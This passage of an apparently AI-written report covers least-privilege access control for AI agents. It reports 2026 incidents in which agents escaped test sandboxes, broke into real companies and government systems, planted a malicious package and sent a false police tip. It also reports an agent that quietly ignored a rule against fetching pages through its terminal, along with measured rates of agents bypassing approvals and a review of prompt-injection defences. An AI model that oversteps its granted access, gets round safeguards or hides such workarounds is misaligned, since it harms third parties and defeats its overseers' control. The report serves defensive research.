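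GPT-5.2 mostly turned to broad tools after temporary failures. It chose one at the outset in only 5 of the 544 cases, but switched to one after trying one narrow tool in 13 cases and after trying two in 35. Without the failures, it might have chosen a broad tool around 1% of the time instead of 9.7%. Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern in several other models, and suggest that repeated errors make an agent doubt its narrow tools. This doubt is partly reasonable, since a person who got two connection errors might also suspect that the third tool relies on the same broken service. But a developer who tests an agent only when everything works will miss most of the problem.

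Averaged over the models, agents used administrator-level rights unnecessarily in 38% of the cases where they had the chance, and bypassed a check or approval in 34%. They made a lasting change where a temporary one would do in 29%, and read more data than necessary in 27%. They were least likely to act on more users or systems than the task involved, at 16%.

Ordinary safety training didn't fix the habit of using needlessly broad tools. Yang and colleagues applied AgentAlign, a method for teaching agents to refuse harmful requests, to two small models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but needless use of broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. For Ministral-8B, needless use fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. Training a model to refuse requests for malware doesn't teach it which of two legitimate tools to use for a calendar.

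Direct instructions worked better. The researchers told the models to prefer the least privileged tool, to avoid elevated permissions unless necessary, and to retry at the same privilege level before moving up. This reduced the needless use of broad tools, but the effect weakened once the narrow tools began to fail.

Training aimed at the habit had the largest effect. The researchers showed three small Qwen models examples of careful tool choice, then rewarded them for finishing tasks with narrow tools. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and a 4-billion-parameter model that reasons before acting ended at 18.9%. Scores on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and tool choice mostly fell by less than two points, and the largest drop was 3.3 points.

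After this training, Qwen3-8B still did worse than five of the untrained models in the table. The training tasks also had the same design as the test, including the division into narrow and broad tools, so the models may have learned the pattern of the exercise as well as the principle.

A simulation with six interchangeable tools is far simpler than most real work, where tools overlap only partly and a job may need several of them in sequence. Using the simulated broad tools also had no real consequences, and the agents were free to use every tool in the list. The results show a tendency to take unnecessary privilege when it is available, but not how often agents try to get privilege they haven't been given.

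### What agents reached in 2026

Several real incidents this year bear on that second question.

In July, OpenAI agents that were meant to practise attacks inside an isolated test environment got out to the internet and entered the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 agent actions between 9 and 13 July. They believe the agents were looking for the test's reference solutions instead of solving the exercise. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared related to such tests. OpenAI said the main model involved was an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

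YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent was able to change an Australian government system as well as read it. The agent reportedly accessed non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, though outsiders were supposed to see only what the government had published. YAC News is little known, and Australia's forensic investigation was still under way when the outlet reported the case at the end of September.

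Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude had to find a secret on a machine in a fictional network. The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests. Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

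In one of these incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and extracted credentials and several hundred rows of data. In another, an internal research model broke into a system and stopped when it concluded that the system was real.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Nobody had given it an account on the registry or a login to the database. An agent with an internet connection can gain new access as it works, so a list of its initial permissions may badly understate what it can reach.

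Anthropic at first described these cases as closer to operational failures than model failures, because Claude had said it thought everything was simulated. In September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic revised this view and concluded that the models had read the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had pursued the task recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, however, attacked much less often when it saw hints that it lacked authorisation.

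In a milder group of cases, Anthropic had deliberately given agents live web access for their tasks. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) describes agents that exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and accessed data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. A connection that lets an agent read a web page usually also lets it fill in the page's forms.

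In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact, but the White House called them "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

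On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That doesn't mean 80 attacks succeeded, and no court has tested the claim. According to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, OpenAI disputes the accusations and objects that the suit singles it out for risks the whole industry faces.

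The problem isn't confined to those two companies' models. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* recounts that in October, agents probed Epoch AI's live website after a research firm gave them an impossible task and told them never to give up. The firm says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this. When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents still reached the real one.

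Most of these incidents happened in tests, and in many of them the testers told the agent to attack something or switched off safeguards that customers' versions have, so they are poor evidence of how often an office agent would do the same. They are better evidence about access, because in each case the agent could reach more than its developer or the website's owner had intended, and the developer often learned this only afterwards.

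### Why a low rate can still matter

Anthropic also monitored Claude Opus 5 inside the company, mostly on more ordinary work but also in some evaluations. The model tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and tried to access a service illegitimately even less often. It did so to finish the user's task, and Anthropic found no sign of a separate goal.

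An agent may need hundreds of completions (single model outputs) for one job. If each completion had a 0.01% chance of including such an attempt, independently of the others, a job with 200 completions would have about a 2% chance of including at least one ($1-0.9999^{200}\approx 0.02$). At the same rate, a company whose agents produced ten million completions a day would see about 1,000 attempts a day. The true rate is lower than 0.01%, but Anthropic doesn't say by how much.

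Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Those incidents may not all meet Anthropic's definition, but the number is unsurprising at this scale, since a rate of 0.01% produces 10,000 cases in 100 million completions.

The number of attempts is only part of the risk. If agents produce $N$ completions, a share $p$ of which contain an unauthorised attempt, and a share $c$ of those attempts succeed with an average harm $H$, then

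$$\text{expected harm}=N\,p\,c\,H.$$

Wider access can raise $c$ and $H$ even if the model behaves exactly as before. For example, two attempts by early versions of Opus 5 both count towards $p$, but only the second succeeded. In the first, the model tried to search the web from a closed environment with a trick that had worked for an earlier model elsewhere, but this environment didn't have the flaw the trick relied on. In the second, the model lost its login to a service, guessed some common passwords and then got in by another route that somebody had left open.

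The measured rate also depends heavily on which runs a review includes. Anthropic's first review found six runs with unauthorised access among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Its later search covered 481 million transcripts and found seven such runs in all, or one in 69 million. The second rate is about 3,000 times lower because the search included a vast number of transcripts in which nothing like this could have happened, not because the models had become safer.

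Harmful actions can be very rare on average but common in particular circumstances. Anthropic built a simulated version of the misconfigured test, in which the agent could succeed only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and the newer Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In every case, those two models first said, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better in a real one. Still, 30% is thousands of times higher than 0.01%. Opus 5's average is probably low largely because ordinary work rarely leaves an agent with no legitimate way to finish.

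Monitoring can also miss cases, which would make the reported rate too low. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's argument that everything was simulated also misled them. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most of its internal use of agents.

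The rate often rises when an agent meets an obstacle. GPT-5.2 turned to broad tools mainly after narrow ones had failed, and Claude used link-shortening services when its page fetcher refused an address. Taking a permission away can therefore prompt an agent to look for another route, and the restriction reduces the risk only if no other route is open. In one of the monitored cases, Opus 5 was instructed not to fetch web pages through the terminal. When the approved tool couldn't open a page, the model justified ignoring the rule to itself, fetched the page through the terminal and didn't tell the user. It could do this because the terminal still had a connection.

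## How can access be limited to what a task needs, and what does that cost?

Limiting an agent's access interferes little with its work when the request shows which permissions the task needs, and more when some needs become clear only partway through. In their own tests, several designs stop nearly all attacks while agents complete about as many tasks as before, but most of those tests use tasks with predictable needs. A design that checks commands before they run reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 98.3% to 7.7%, but it also blocked 11.1% of legitimate operations.

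### Least privilege and the confused deputy

In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight principles for designing secure systems. One was least privilege, which requires every program and user to work with only the privileges the job needs. Another, complete mediation, requires a system to check every attempt to use a resource, not just the first. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025), Zhang, Su and colleagues argue that developers should apply both principles to AI agents, and that any extra right granted for one action should end with that action.

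Organisations often granted more access than tasks needed even before they used AI agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud services, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, 99.8% of which had more privilege than they needed.

Unused privilege is dangerous partly because of a problem that the programmer Norm Hardy named the "confused deputy" in 1988. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write files in a system directory that also held billing records. A user with no right to change those records told the compiler to save its debugging output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file. The compiler had used its own permission to make a change that the user wasn't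 allowed to make, even though it had no bug in the usual sense.

An agent that obeys planted text makes the same mistake. A stranger who emails the invoice agent has no right to read the company's contracts, but the agent does. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat prompt injection as a way around authorisation, in which the agent acts on a stranger's text with the user's authority. On this view, a mail service should check both that the agent has a valid login and that the right person authorised this particular message.

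### Why agents strain the rule

An agent's permissions are harder to list in advance than a phone app's, because the app does a fixed set of jobs while the agent takes requests in ordinary language. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and nothing else on the site. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs to read the discussion but no longer needs to write. Software could work out the new permissions without the earlier context, which is safe but discards what the agent has learnt. If it keeps the context, text from the issue page may influence what the agent is allowed to do next.

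Sometimes it becomes clear what access an agent needs only after it has started a task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the agent only needs to find that email. The task in the email is to summarise the user's recent messages and post the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent also needs to read other mail and post a message. An attacker's instruction would also arrive as text in an email that calls for more access.

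A fixed set of permissions broad enough for every task will be too broad for most of them. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant whose user connects it to GitHub with an older type of access token. The agent can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. It needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. A token limited to reading that repository would be safer, but the user's next task might be to repair a failing build, which requires writing code.

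### Five places to cut access

Suppose a user asks an agent to email Dana the March invoice. The developer can limit the tools the agent sees, the individual calls it makes, the arguments of those calls, the data it gets back, and the authority it passes to helpers.

For this task, the agent needs to search the invoice folder, look up a contact and send mail. It doesn't need to delete files or make payments, so the harness can leave those tools off the list.

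By checking each call, the harness can also limit when calls happen and how many are made. It could refuse to send anything until the agent has found the invoice, and refuse a second message once the first has gone. Limiting the combined effect of many permitted calls is harder, and Surapani and colleagues count it among the main unsolved problems. An agent that may send one file at a time can still send a whole archive through calls that each look acceptable.

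Permission to send mail normally lets an agent send any message to anyone. If the task is to send Dana the March file, a rule on the mail tool's arguments can require that the recipient be Dana's address in the company directory and that the attachment be that file. Without such a rule, an attacker who persuades the agent to change the recipient needs no further permission.

A search may return more than the task needs, such as a list of every customer's invoices with their bank details. Software between the tool and the model can pass on only the matching file, so the agent can't leak the rest. Zhang and colleagues propose such a filter for a user's personal data. But the filter has to judge what is relevant, and if two files are called "March invoice", it may remove the detail the agent needs to tell them apart.

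Finally, the agent might ask a helper to find the invoice. The helper needs to read one folder but doesn't need to send mail. If it inherits all of the main agent's permissions, an attacker who plants text in a file it reads can exploit all of them. In *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), software limits the permissions for the whole task before the agent reads any text from the code repository. The main agent still proposes each helper's permissions, but they can't exceed that limit.

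### Hiding a tool and removing a permission

Hiding a tool from the model saves context, but doesn't by itself remove any permissions. If the agent has a terminal on a machine that stores the company's mail password, it can still send mail when the mail tool is hidden. Something outside the model has to enforce the limit. The harness can reject calls to tools that aren't on the list, the mail service can refuse the agent's credentials, or the operating system can block the connection.

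Many harnesses do not check whether each tool call is authorised. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audits several frameworks for building agents. The frameworks let developers choose which tools to offer, but by default they did not check the resulting calls.

Instructing a model to follow access rules is also a weak substitute for enforcing them. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) told Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to require approval before any dangerous action, then had each model rule on 150 proposed operations five times. By his count, the models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous ones. That figure overstates their failures because he counted a request for approval as permission, assuming that an unattended agent would approve its own request. The models' inconsistency is better evidence, since the five rulings on the same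 operation agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model, even at the setting that should produce the least variation.

### Rules on tools and arguments

Shi and colleagues built Progent, which checks every tool call against rules about tool names and arguments and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An automated logic checker then tests each change. If the change would permit any call that the old rules blocked, it needs approval. Otherwise, Progent applies it at once.

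In the to-do example, the first rules allow only a search for Alice's email. After the agent reads it, the rule-writing model proposes access to recent mail and Slack, which needs approval. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting messages to that name, and this change takes effect automatically. If a recent email contained a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider, it might lead the rule-writing model to propose permission to send email. That would expand the agent's access, so the approver would still have to allow it.

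Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking, travel and chat tasks while reading data that contains planted instructions. On Agent Security Bench, a similar test, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that agents remained about as useful in both. Only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval. That share would be higher for work like the to-do list, where each new message can require new access.

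A benchmark's attack success rate can miss real harm. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into fixed rules and tests them on AgentDojo with two open models, Gemma and Llama. Without the rules, planted instructions succeeded in 46.5% of the banking cases for Gemma and 44.1% for Llama. With the rules, both rates fell to zero. But planted instructions still diverted payments to the wrong recipients when these were already known payees, and the benchmark's attack count did not include those cases. In the office tasks, Llama also carried out an attacker's deletion orders in nine cases outside that count.

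A stricter list of payees can block legitimate payments. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a gateway let agents pay only recipients on an approved list. With no attack present, the share of banking tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% for both models tested, because the gateway blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee. The test had only 20 pairs of task and attack, so the 20-point drop is weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere. No attack succeeded with or without the gateway, so the test couldn't show a reduction in successful attacks, although the gateway did block seven calls that served the attackers' aims.

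### Permissions derived from the task

MiniScope, a system from 2025, tries to find the smallest set of permissions that a task needs. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), it uses the fact that some permissions contain others, as access to a whole mailbox contains access to one folder. It then assigns costs and solves an optimisation problem, which in simplified form is

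$$\min_S \sum_{p\in S} c_p\quad\text{such that } S \text{ covers every call the task needs,}$$

where $S$ is a set of permissions and $c_p$ is the cost assigned to permission $p$.

There may be more than one smallest set of permissions. An agent might find the invoice either by reading every message from one sender or by reading the subject line of every message in the mailbox. Neither permission contains the other, so someone has to decide which is worse and set the costs in the formula accordingly. For the same reason, a tester checking for over-privilege can't fairly penalise an agent for choosing either set.

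In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that even the smallest set of ordinary permissions is too broad. OAuth is the standard that lets a user connect an app to an account without sharing the password. It typically grants a type of action, such as transferring money, without fixing the amount or the recipient. An agent with permission to transfer $100 to Bob can therefore usually transfer any amount to anyone. Finer permissions don't fully solve this, because a request can depend on a value that nobody knows yet, such as a quarter of an account balance.

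Their design, PAuth, sends the user's request to each service involved. Suppose the user asks to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account. A language model at Chase translates the request into the exact call Chase should expect, a payment to Citi of one quarter of the balance Citi reports. Citi signs the balance so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 and rejects one of $101. The user is asked about any call that doesn't match the request.

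PAuth accepted all the calls needed for 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 calls that the researchers had altered, for example by changing an amount or skipping a condition. Forty-four of the tasks needed at least three tool calls. Even if the tasks were a random sample of real work, a perfect score on 100 would be compatible with PAuth wrongly blocking up to about 3% of legitimate tasks.

The larger limitation is that Sharma and colleagues assume an unambiguous request that the user has carefully reviewed. "Email Dana the March invoice" nearly meets that standard if there is only one Dana and one such invoice. "Do what Alice's email says" doesn't state the steps, so PAuth would probably have to ask the user about them. The design also requires every service to run a language model that translates requests correctly, so one company can't adopt it alone.

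### Separating instructions from data

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL, which divides work between two language models. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A quarantined model reads untrusted material but has no tools. A separate program carries out the plan, records where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against the rules before making it.

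For the invoice task, the privileged model would write a short program that finds the March file, looks up Dana's address and sends the file there. The quarantined model might read a batch of messages to work out which attachment is the invoice. If one message contains an instruction to send the file to someone else, the quarantined model cannot act on it. It could still return the wrong file or address, but the program records that the value came from an untrusted message and can block its use as a recipient.

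CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while the agent completed a comparable share of tasks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*. Its protection doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack, which is an advantage over training the model to resist attacks.

The same separation makes open-ended work difficult. The privileged model can plan the invoice task without reading any mail, but it can't plan how to complete Alice's to-do list, because the steps are in the email. Changing the plan based on the email's contents would remove the protection. Christodorescu and colleagues add that designs of this kind need tools with clear meanings, such as "send mail". An agent that works by moving a mouse produces clicks, and a rule about clicks can't easily distinguish a message to Dana from a message to a stranger.

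### Showing a tool only when the next step needs it

Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, change the list of tools at every step. Their software records the facts the agent has established so far and searches for a route from there to the goal. It shows only the tools for the next step on that route, and a tool that can change something must pass a further check. If $s$ is the set of established facts, $R$ the facts the tool needs in order to run, and $A$ the authorisations it needs, then the tool can appear only if

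$$R\subseteq s\quad\text{and}\quad A\subseteq s.$$

In one example, the user asks the agent to reply to Dana's email about the budget. The sending tool won't work until a trusted step confirms the recipient, so the agent can't send anything before then, even if a planted instruction causes it to try.

The researchers tested the method on 182 simulated tasks with a library of 100 tools. As a worst case, they used a simple program that obeyed every planted instruction if the necessary tool was visible. When all the tools were visible, every attack succeeded. When the software showed only the tools for the next step, without the authorisation check, 25% succeeded. With the check, none did, and the program still completed every task. In tests with seven real language models, including Claude Opus 4, the check also reduced the success rate from 25% to zero. The models used about 17% more tokens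 with the check, because confirming a recipient can take an extra step.

These results are close to true by definition, since an agent can't call a tool that the harness won't run. They are stronger evidence that the idea is consistent than that it would work well in an office. The researchers wrote the descriptions of what each tool requires and produces, and real tools rarely come with such precise descriptions. Half of the tasks that needed authorisation failed because one badly chosen setting gave too little weight to risk in route planning.

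The protection also ends once the tool appears. After the software confirms Dana as the recipient, the planted text is still in the agent's context, and the agent could put another address in the message. Iyer and Suresh Babu exclude such attacks from their claim, so their method needs a separate rule on the tool's arguments. The method fails completely if an attacker's text can create the record of authorisation.

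### Making privilege a cost in the agent's plan

Most of these designs block an action after the agent has chosen it. In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed also showing the agent what each choice costs in privilege, so that it can plan to use less. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more for a limited time. Borrowing draws on a budget that refills gradually. The cost per minute is

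$$\rho=\frac{1}{1-\phi}\sum_g h_g\,w_g.$$

Here $w_g$ is the power of each borrowed permission $g$, set at 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor $h_g$ starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The variable $\phi$ measures how close the session is to a forbidden combination, such as untrusted text together with sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something.

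Suppose a coding agent has read public issues, which count as untrusted text. This gives it one of the three forbidden properties, so $\phi$ is 1/3 and reading a repository's code uses 1.5 units per minute. Adding permission to write to that public repository raises $\phi$ to 2/3, the total power to 4 and the rate to 12 units per minute. If the agent borrows both permissions at the start and holds them for 20 minutes, it uses 240 units. In the researchers' example, an agent that diagnoses the fault first, borrows write access only for the repair and then returns both permissions uses 93 units.

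The researchers also simulated an agent that obeys a planted instruction to collect and publish private code. It read eight private repositories before its budget ran out, so the budget limited the exposure but didn't prevent it. A fixed ban on that combination, which no budget can override, stopped the agent from publishing the code.

That ban could also stop the invoice task. If the March invoice is in a supplier's email, the agent has to read untrusted text and sensitive data, and sending the file to Dana would combine all three properties, which the ban forbids. The owner would have to make an exception to allow what the user explicitly asked for. If the invoice is in the company's own folder, the task involves only two of the properties and can go ahead.

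The proposal has no measured attack rate, completion rate or false-denial rate. The researchers chose the numbers in their simulation to illustrate the idea, and they leave open whether agents would respond to the costs. Yang and colleagues' experiments give some reason for doubt, because telling models to prefer narrow tools worked less well once those tools began to fail. An attacker could also use up the budget and block legitimate work.

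### What the cut from 98.3% to 7.7% shows

Jing's design governs commands on a computer instead of calls to office services. One component drafts an action, another checks it against 17 rules, a third runs it, and a fourth reviews the records. Each approval works only once and covers only the exact file that was checked. Without the second limit, an agent could get approval for a harmless script and then replace its contents. The system blocked 90.3% of attempts to alter or misuse an approval when the component that runs the script also checked the file, and 61.3% when it did not.

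The headline figures come from only two parts of the 313-case benchmark. The attack rate covers 117 attempts to disguise a forbidden command, for example by writing a file's location in an unusual form. The false-denial rate covers 54 legitimate operations.

| Set-up | Disguised attacks permitted | Legitimate operations denied |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules that match the text of a command | 43.6% | 0% |
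| All four components | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four components and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox here is an operating-system limit on where the agent can write. It accounts for the last drop in attacks, from 36 of the 117 to nine, and for all six false denials. These denials happened largely because the rules let the agent write to a temporary folder but the sandbox didn't. A developer could avoid some of them by making the rules and the sandbox match.

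Jing's simulation of the sandbox first denied 11 of 54 legitimate operations, or 20.4%. He then removed five of those denials, leaving six, after concluding that the operations only read data, which the real sandbox allows. That correction seems reasonable, but he made it after seeing the result. With only 54 operations, the true false-denial rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%.

The 7.7% also comes from the simulation. When Jing ran a set of disguised commands against the real sandbox, five of the 66 with usable results (7.6%) took effect. The close match is partly luck, because the five successful commands were not the ones the simulation had predicted. One was able to delete a file outside the agent's working folder because the file was on another drive. The evidence that the sandbox helps is stronger than the evidence for the exact rate. In 88 paired runs, switching it off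 turned 45 refusals into executed commands and never had the opposite effect.

The benchmark starts after an agent has proposed an action, so it can show which disguised actions get past a particular set of checks, but not how often an agent would try them or how many whole jobs would fail. A job that writes only to the permitted folder might never be denied, while one that needs the temporary folder might be denied several times. Jing also built both the system and the test, and ran them on a single Windows computer.

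### Comparing the designs

| Design | Attack success in its test | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo | About as useful as before |
| PAuth | All 634 altered calls blocked | All 100 tasks accepted |
| CaMeL | Nearly all attacks eliminated on AgentDojo | Comparable share of tasks completed |
| Tools shown one step at a time | 100% to 0% in a simulation | All tasks completed |
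| Jing's four components and sandbox | 98.3% to 7.7% | 11.1% of operations denied |
| Approved list of payees | 0% with and without the list | Completed tasks fell from 100% to 80% |
| Privilege as a cost | Not measured | Not measured |

The table can't be used to rank the designs, because "attack success" doesn't mean the same thing for all of them. In Progent's tests, an attack succeeds when planted text makes a language model do something harmful. The tests of PAuth and Jing's system start with a harmful action and measure only whether the check stops it. Completion rates can also miss false denials, since an agent that is wrongly refused may finish the task another way.

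A low attack success rate may also reflect the model's own resistance to attacks rather than a good limit on access. *Bounded Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the run, as though the attacker had taken over the model. Tests like this remain useful as models become more resistant to attacks.

### When a limit is nearly free, and when it costs work

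Whether a limit is worth its false denials depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a limit wrongly stops 5% of tasks and reduces attack success from 40% to 1%, and that one task in 1,000 meets an attack. In 1,000 tasks, the limit causes 50 false denials and prevents 0.39 successful attacks on average. The limit is worthwhile if a successful attack does more than about 130 times as much harm as a false denial. An attack that sends out a company's contracts could easily do that much harm. If the model already resists all but 0.2% of attacks, as Claude Opus 5 did against single attempts in one benchmark, a successful attack would have to do 25,000 times as much harm as a false denial. A resistant model therefore weakens the case for limits that often block legitimate tasks, but not for limits that don't interfere with them.

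Some limits have almost no effect on what an agent can complete. If a tool isn't helping, removing it can't reduce the number of tasks the agent completes, and it may help a model that struggles with long tool lists. *SkillScope* (2026) found that 6,590 of 68,312 published skills, almost 10%, could take actions beyond what the user's task required. Restricting these skills removed about 89% of those actions in tests, and the agents still completed their legitimate tasks. Limiting a tool's arguments also has little effect when the request supplies the values. For example, an agent asked to email Dana can still do so if it can't email anyone else.

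Someone still has to set up the limits. The system in *Bounded Agents* needed a separate classification of actions, forbidden combinations and keywords for each area of work. That effort makes sense for a company that handles thousands of invoices, but perhaps not for a one-time task.

Limits prevent legitimate work when nobody could have predicted what access it would need. The payee list blocked a legitimate payment because the recipient was new, and a plan written before the agent opens Alice's email can't include the jobs she lists there. A longer record of past tasks would help only with needs that recur. For other needs, the developer has to choose between granting permissions that most tasks won't use and making the agent stop until someone approves more.

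## Who should widen an agent's access, and on what evidence?

Whoever is responsible for the data or system at risk should decide in advance which permissions an agent gets, what limits apply and when the permissions expire. Asking users to approve each action works less well. In a study described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), people caught only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, and they did worse after they had already reviewed many requests. An agent's record of good conduct helps, but it is weak evidence of how the agent would use a permission it has never had.

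### Positions on widening access

One view is that agents should earn access through their record. In Parkinson and colleagues' cautious version, an agent's owner considers making temporary permissions permanent if the agent keeps using them for legitimate work. The best argument for this approach is that the record comes from real work, with its odd requests and broken tools, which no test fully reproduces.

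However, a clean record can't rule out rare failures. Even 1,000 tasks without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%. The record may also stop applying when the developer upgrades the model or the agent meets an unfamiliar obstacle. For instance, Claude Opus 5's good record in ordinary work didn't hold in the simulation where it could succeed only by going out of scope.

Another approach is to give the agent broad access inside an isolated environment and control what goes in and out. OpenAI now trains its most capable models this way, without internet access. Isolation limits the harm an agent can do however it behaves, so nobody has to predict its behavior or approve each command.

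The main objection is that boundaries have gaps and useful work often has to cross them. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI kept a few connections for logging, metrics and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had its own agents attack these services, and the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolation as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Restricting an agent to a copy of a customer database, for example, protects the original but also prevents the agent from correcting a customer's address in it.

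Some developers withhold certain permissions from agents, however good the agents' records are. Parkinson and colleagues propose ceilings, set by an organisation's security staff, that could forbid an action such as deleting a repository. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an auto mode in which software reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Under the mode's "hard denies", the software is never supposed to approve sending code or secrets to an outsider. The argument for such bans is that if an outcome is bad enough, a good record of any length can't show that the risk is acceptable.

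But a ban also stops legitimate work, and people may then work around it. In Claude Code, users can switch auto mode off or run the forbidden command themselves. The ban also works only if the software recognises the action. An earlier version of the software missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues take the strictest position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They argue that risks to people increase as users cede more control to an agent, and that developers should not build agents that write and run their own code outside constraints set in advance. This is a strong argument against full autonomy, but it doesn't settle how much access to give more limited agents. A support agent that can write to one database is far from fully autonomous, and its owner still has to decide whether to grant that access. The argument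 also assumes that people can use the control they keep, which the evidence on approvals puts in doubt.

An owner can combine these approaches. For example, a company can ban a few permissions, isolate the agent for risky work and use the agent's record to help make the remaining decisions about access.

### The theory of least autonomy

Reviewers who check each agent's permissions separately can miss what several agents can do together. In an example from *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026), one agent requests the release of a resource and also writes the evidence that a second agent reads before approving the release. Each agent's permissions look sensible, but the first agent can influence the decision on its own request.

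Parisel measures how widely an agent's permissions spread across an organisation. He arranges its resources in a tree, with the whole organisation at depth 0, divisions at depth 1, departments at depth 2 and so on. If $D$ is the depth of the smallest unit that contains two different resources, the distance between them is

$$d=F\cdot 2^{-(2D+1)},$$

where $F$ runs from 1 to 2 and rises with the sensitivity of the resources. In his example, a wire-transfer system in Finance and a signing key in Engineering both belong to the Operations division, so $D$ is 1. With $F$ at 1.75, they are about 0.22 apart. Two sensitive resources that have only the whole company in common are 0.88 apart, and two in the same finance team are 0.014 apart.

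In this model, one agent can influence another if it can write something that the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The analysis draws a link between them when their permissions span at least a distance $\theta$, which the owner chooses. An agent's "effective autonomy" is everything it can do itself, plus everything that agents further along its chain of links can do. A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

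- No agent's effective autonomy includes two actions further apart than a second limit, $\tau$.
- The owner has explicitly allowed every link.
- No linked agents can combine their permissions in a forbidden way, such as by influencing the approval of their own request or by joining two areas that company policy keeps separate.

Parisel proves that the distance between two resources is never greater than the larger of their distances to any third resource, so the resources fall into nested groups, as departments do on an organisation chart. He also proves that lowering $\theta$, which makes the setting stricter, or adding agents to a group never removes a forbidden combination that the analysis has already found.

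Neither proof shows that meeting the conditions makes a system safe. Parisel reports no experiments. The owner has to supply the tree, the sensitivity ratings and both limits. The distance doesn't depend on what an agent does to a resource, so it is zero between reading a database and deleting it, though other parts of the analysis may still treat them differently. The theory also leaves out time, so it can't represent a permission that expires. Its main practical use may be to make owners ask which other agents will read what a given agent writes.

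### What a 93% approval rate shows

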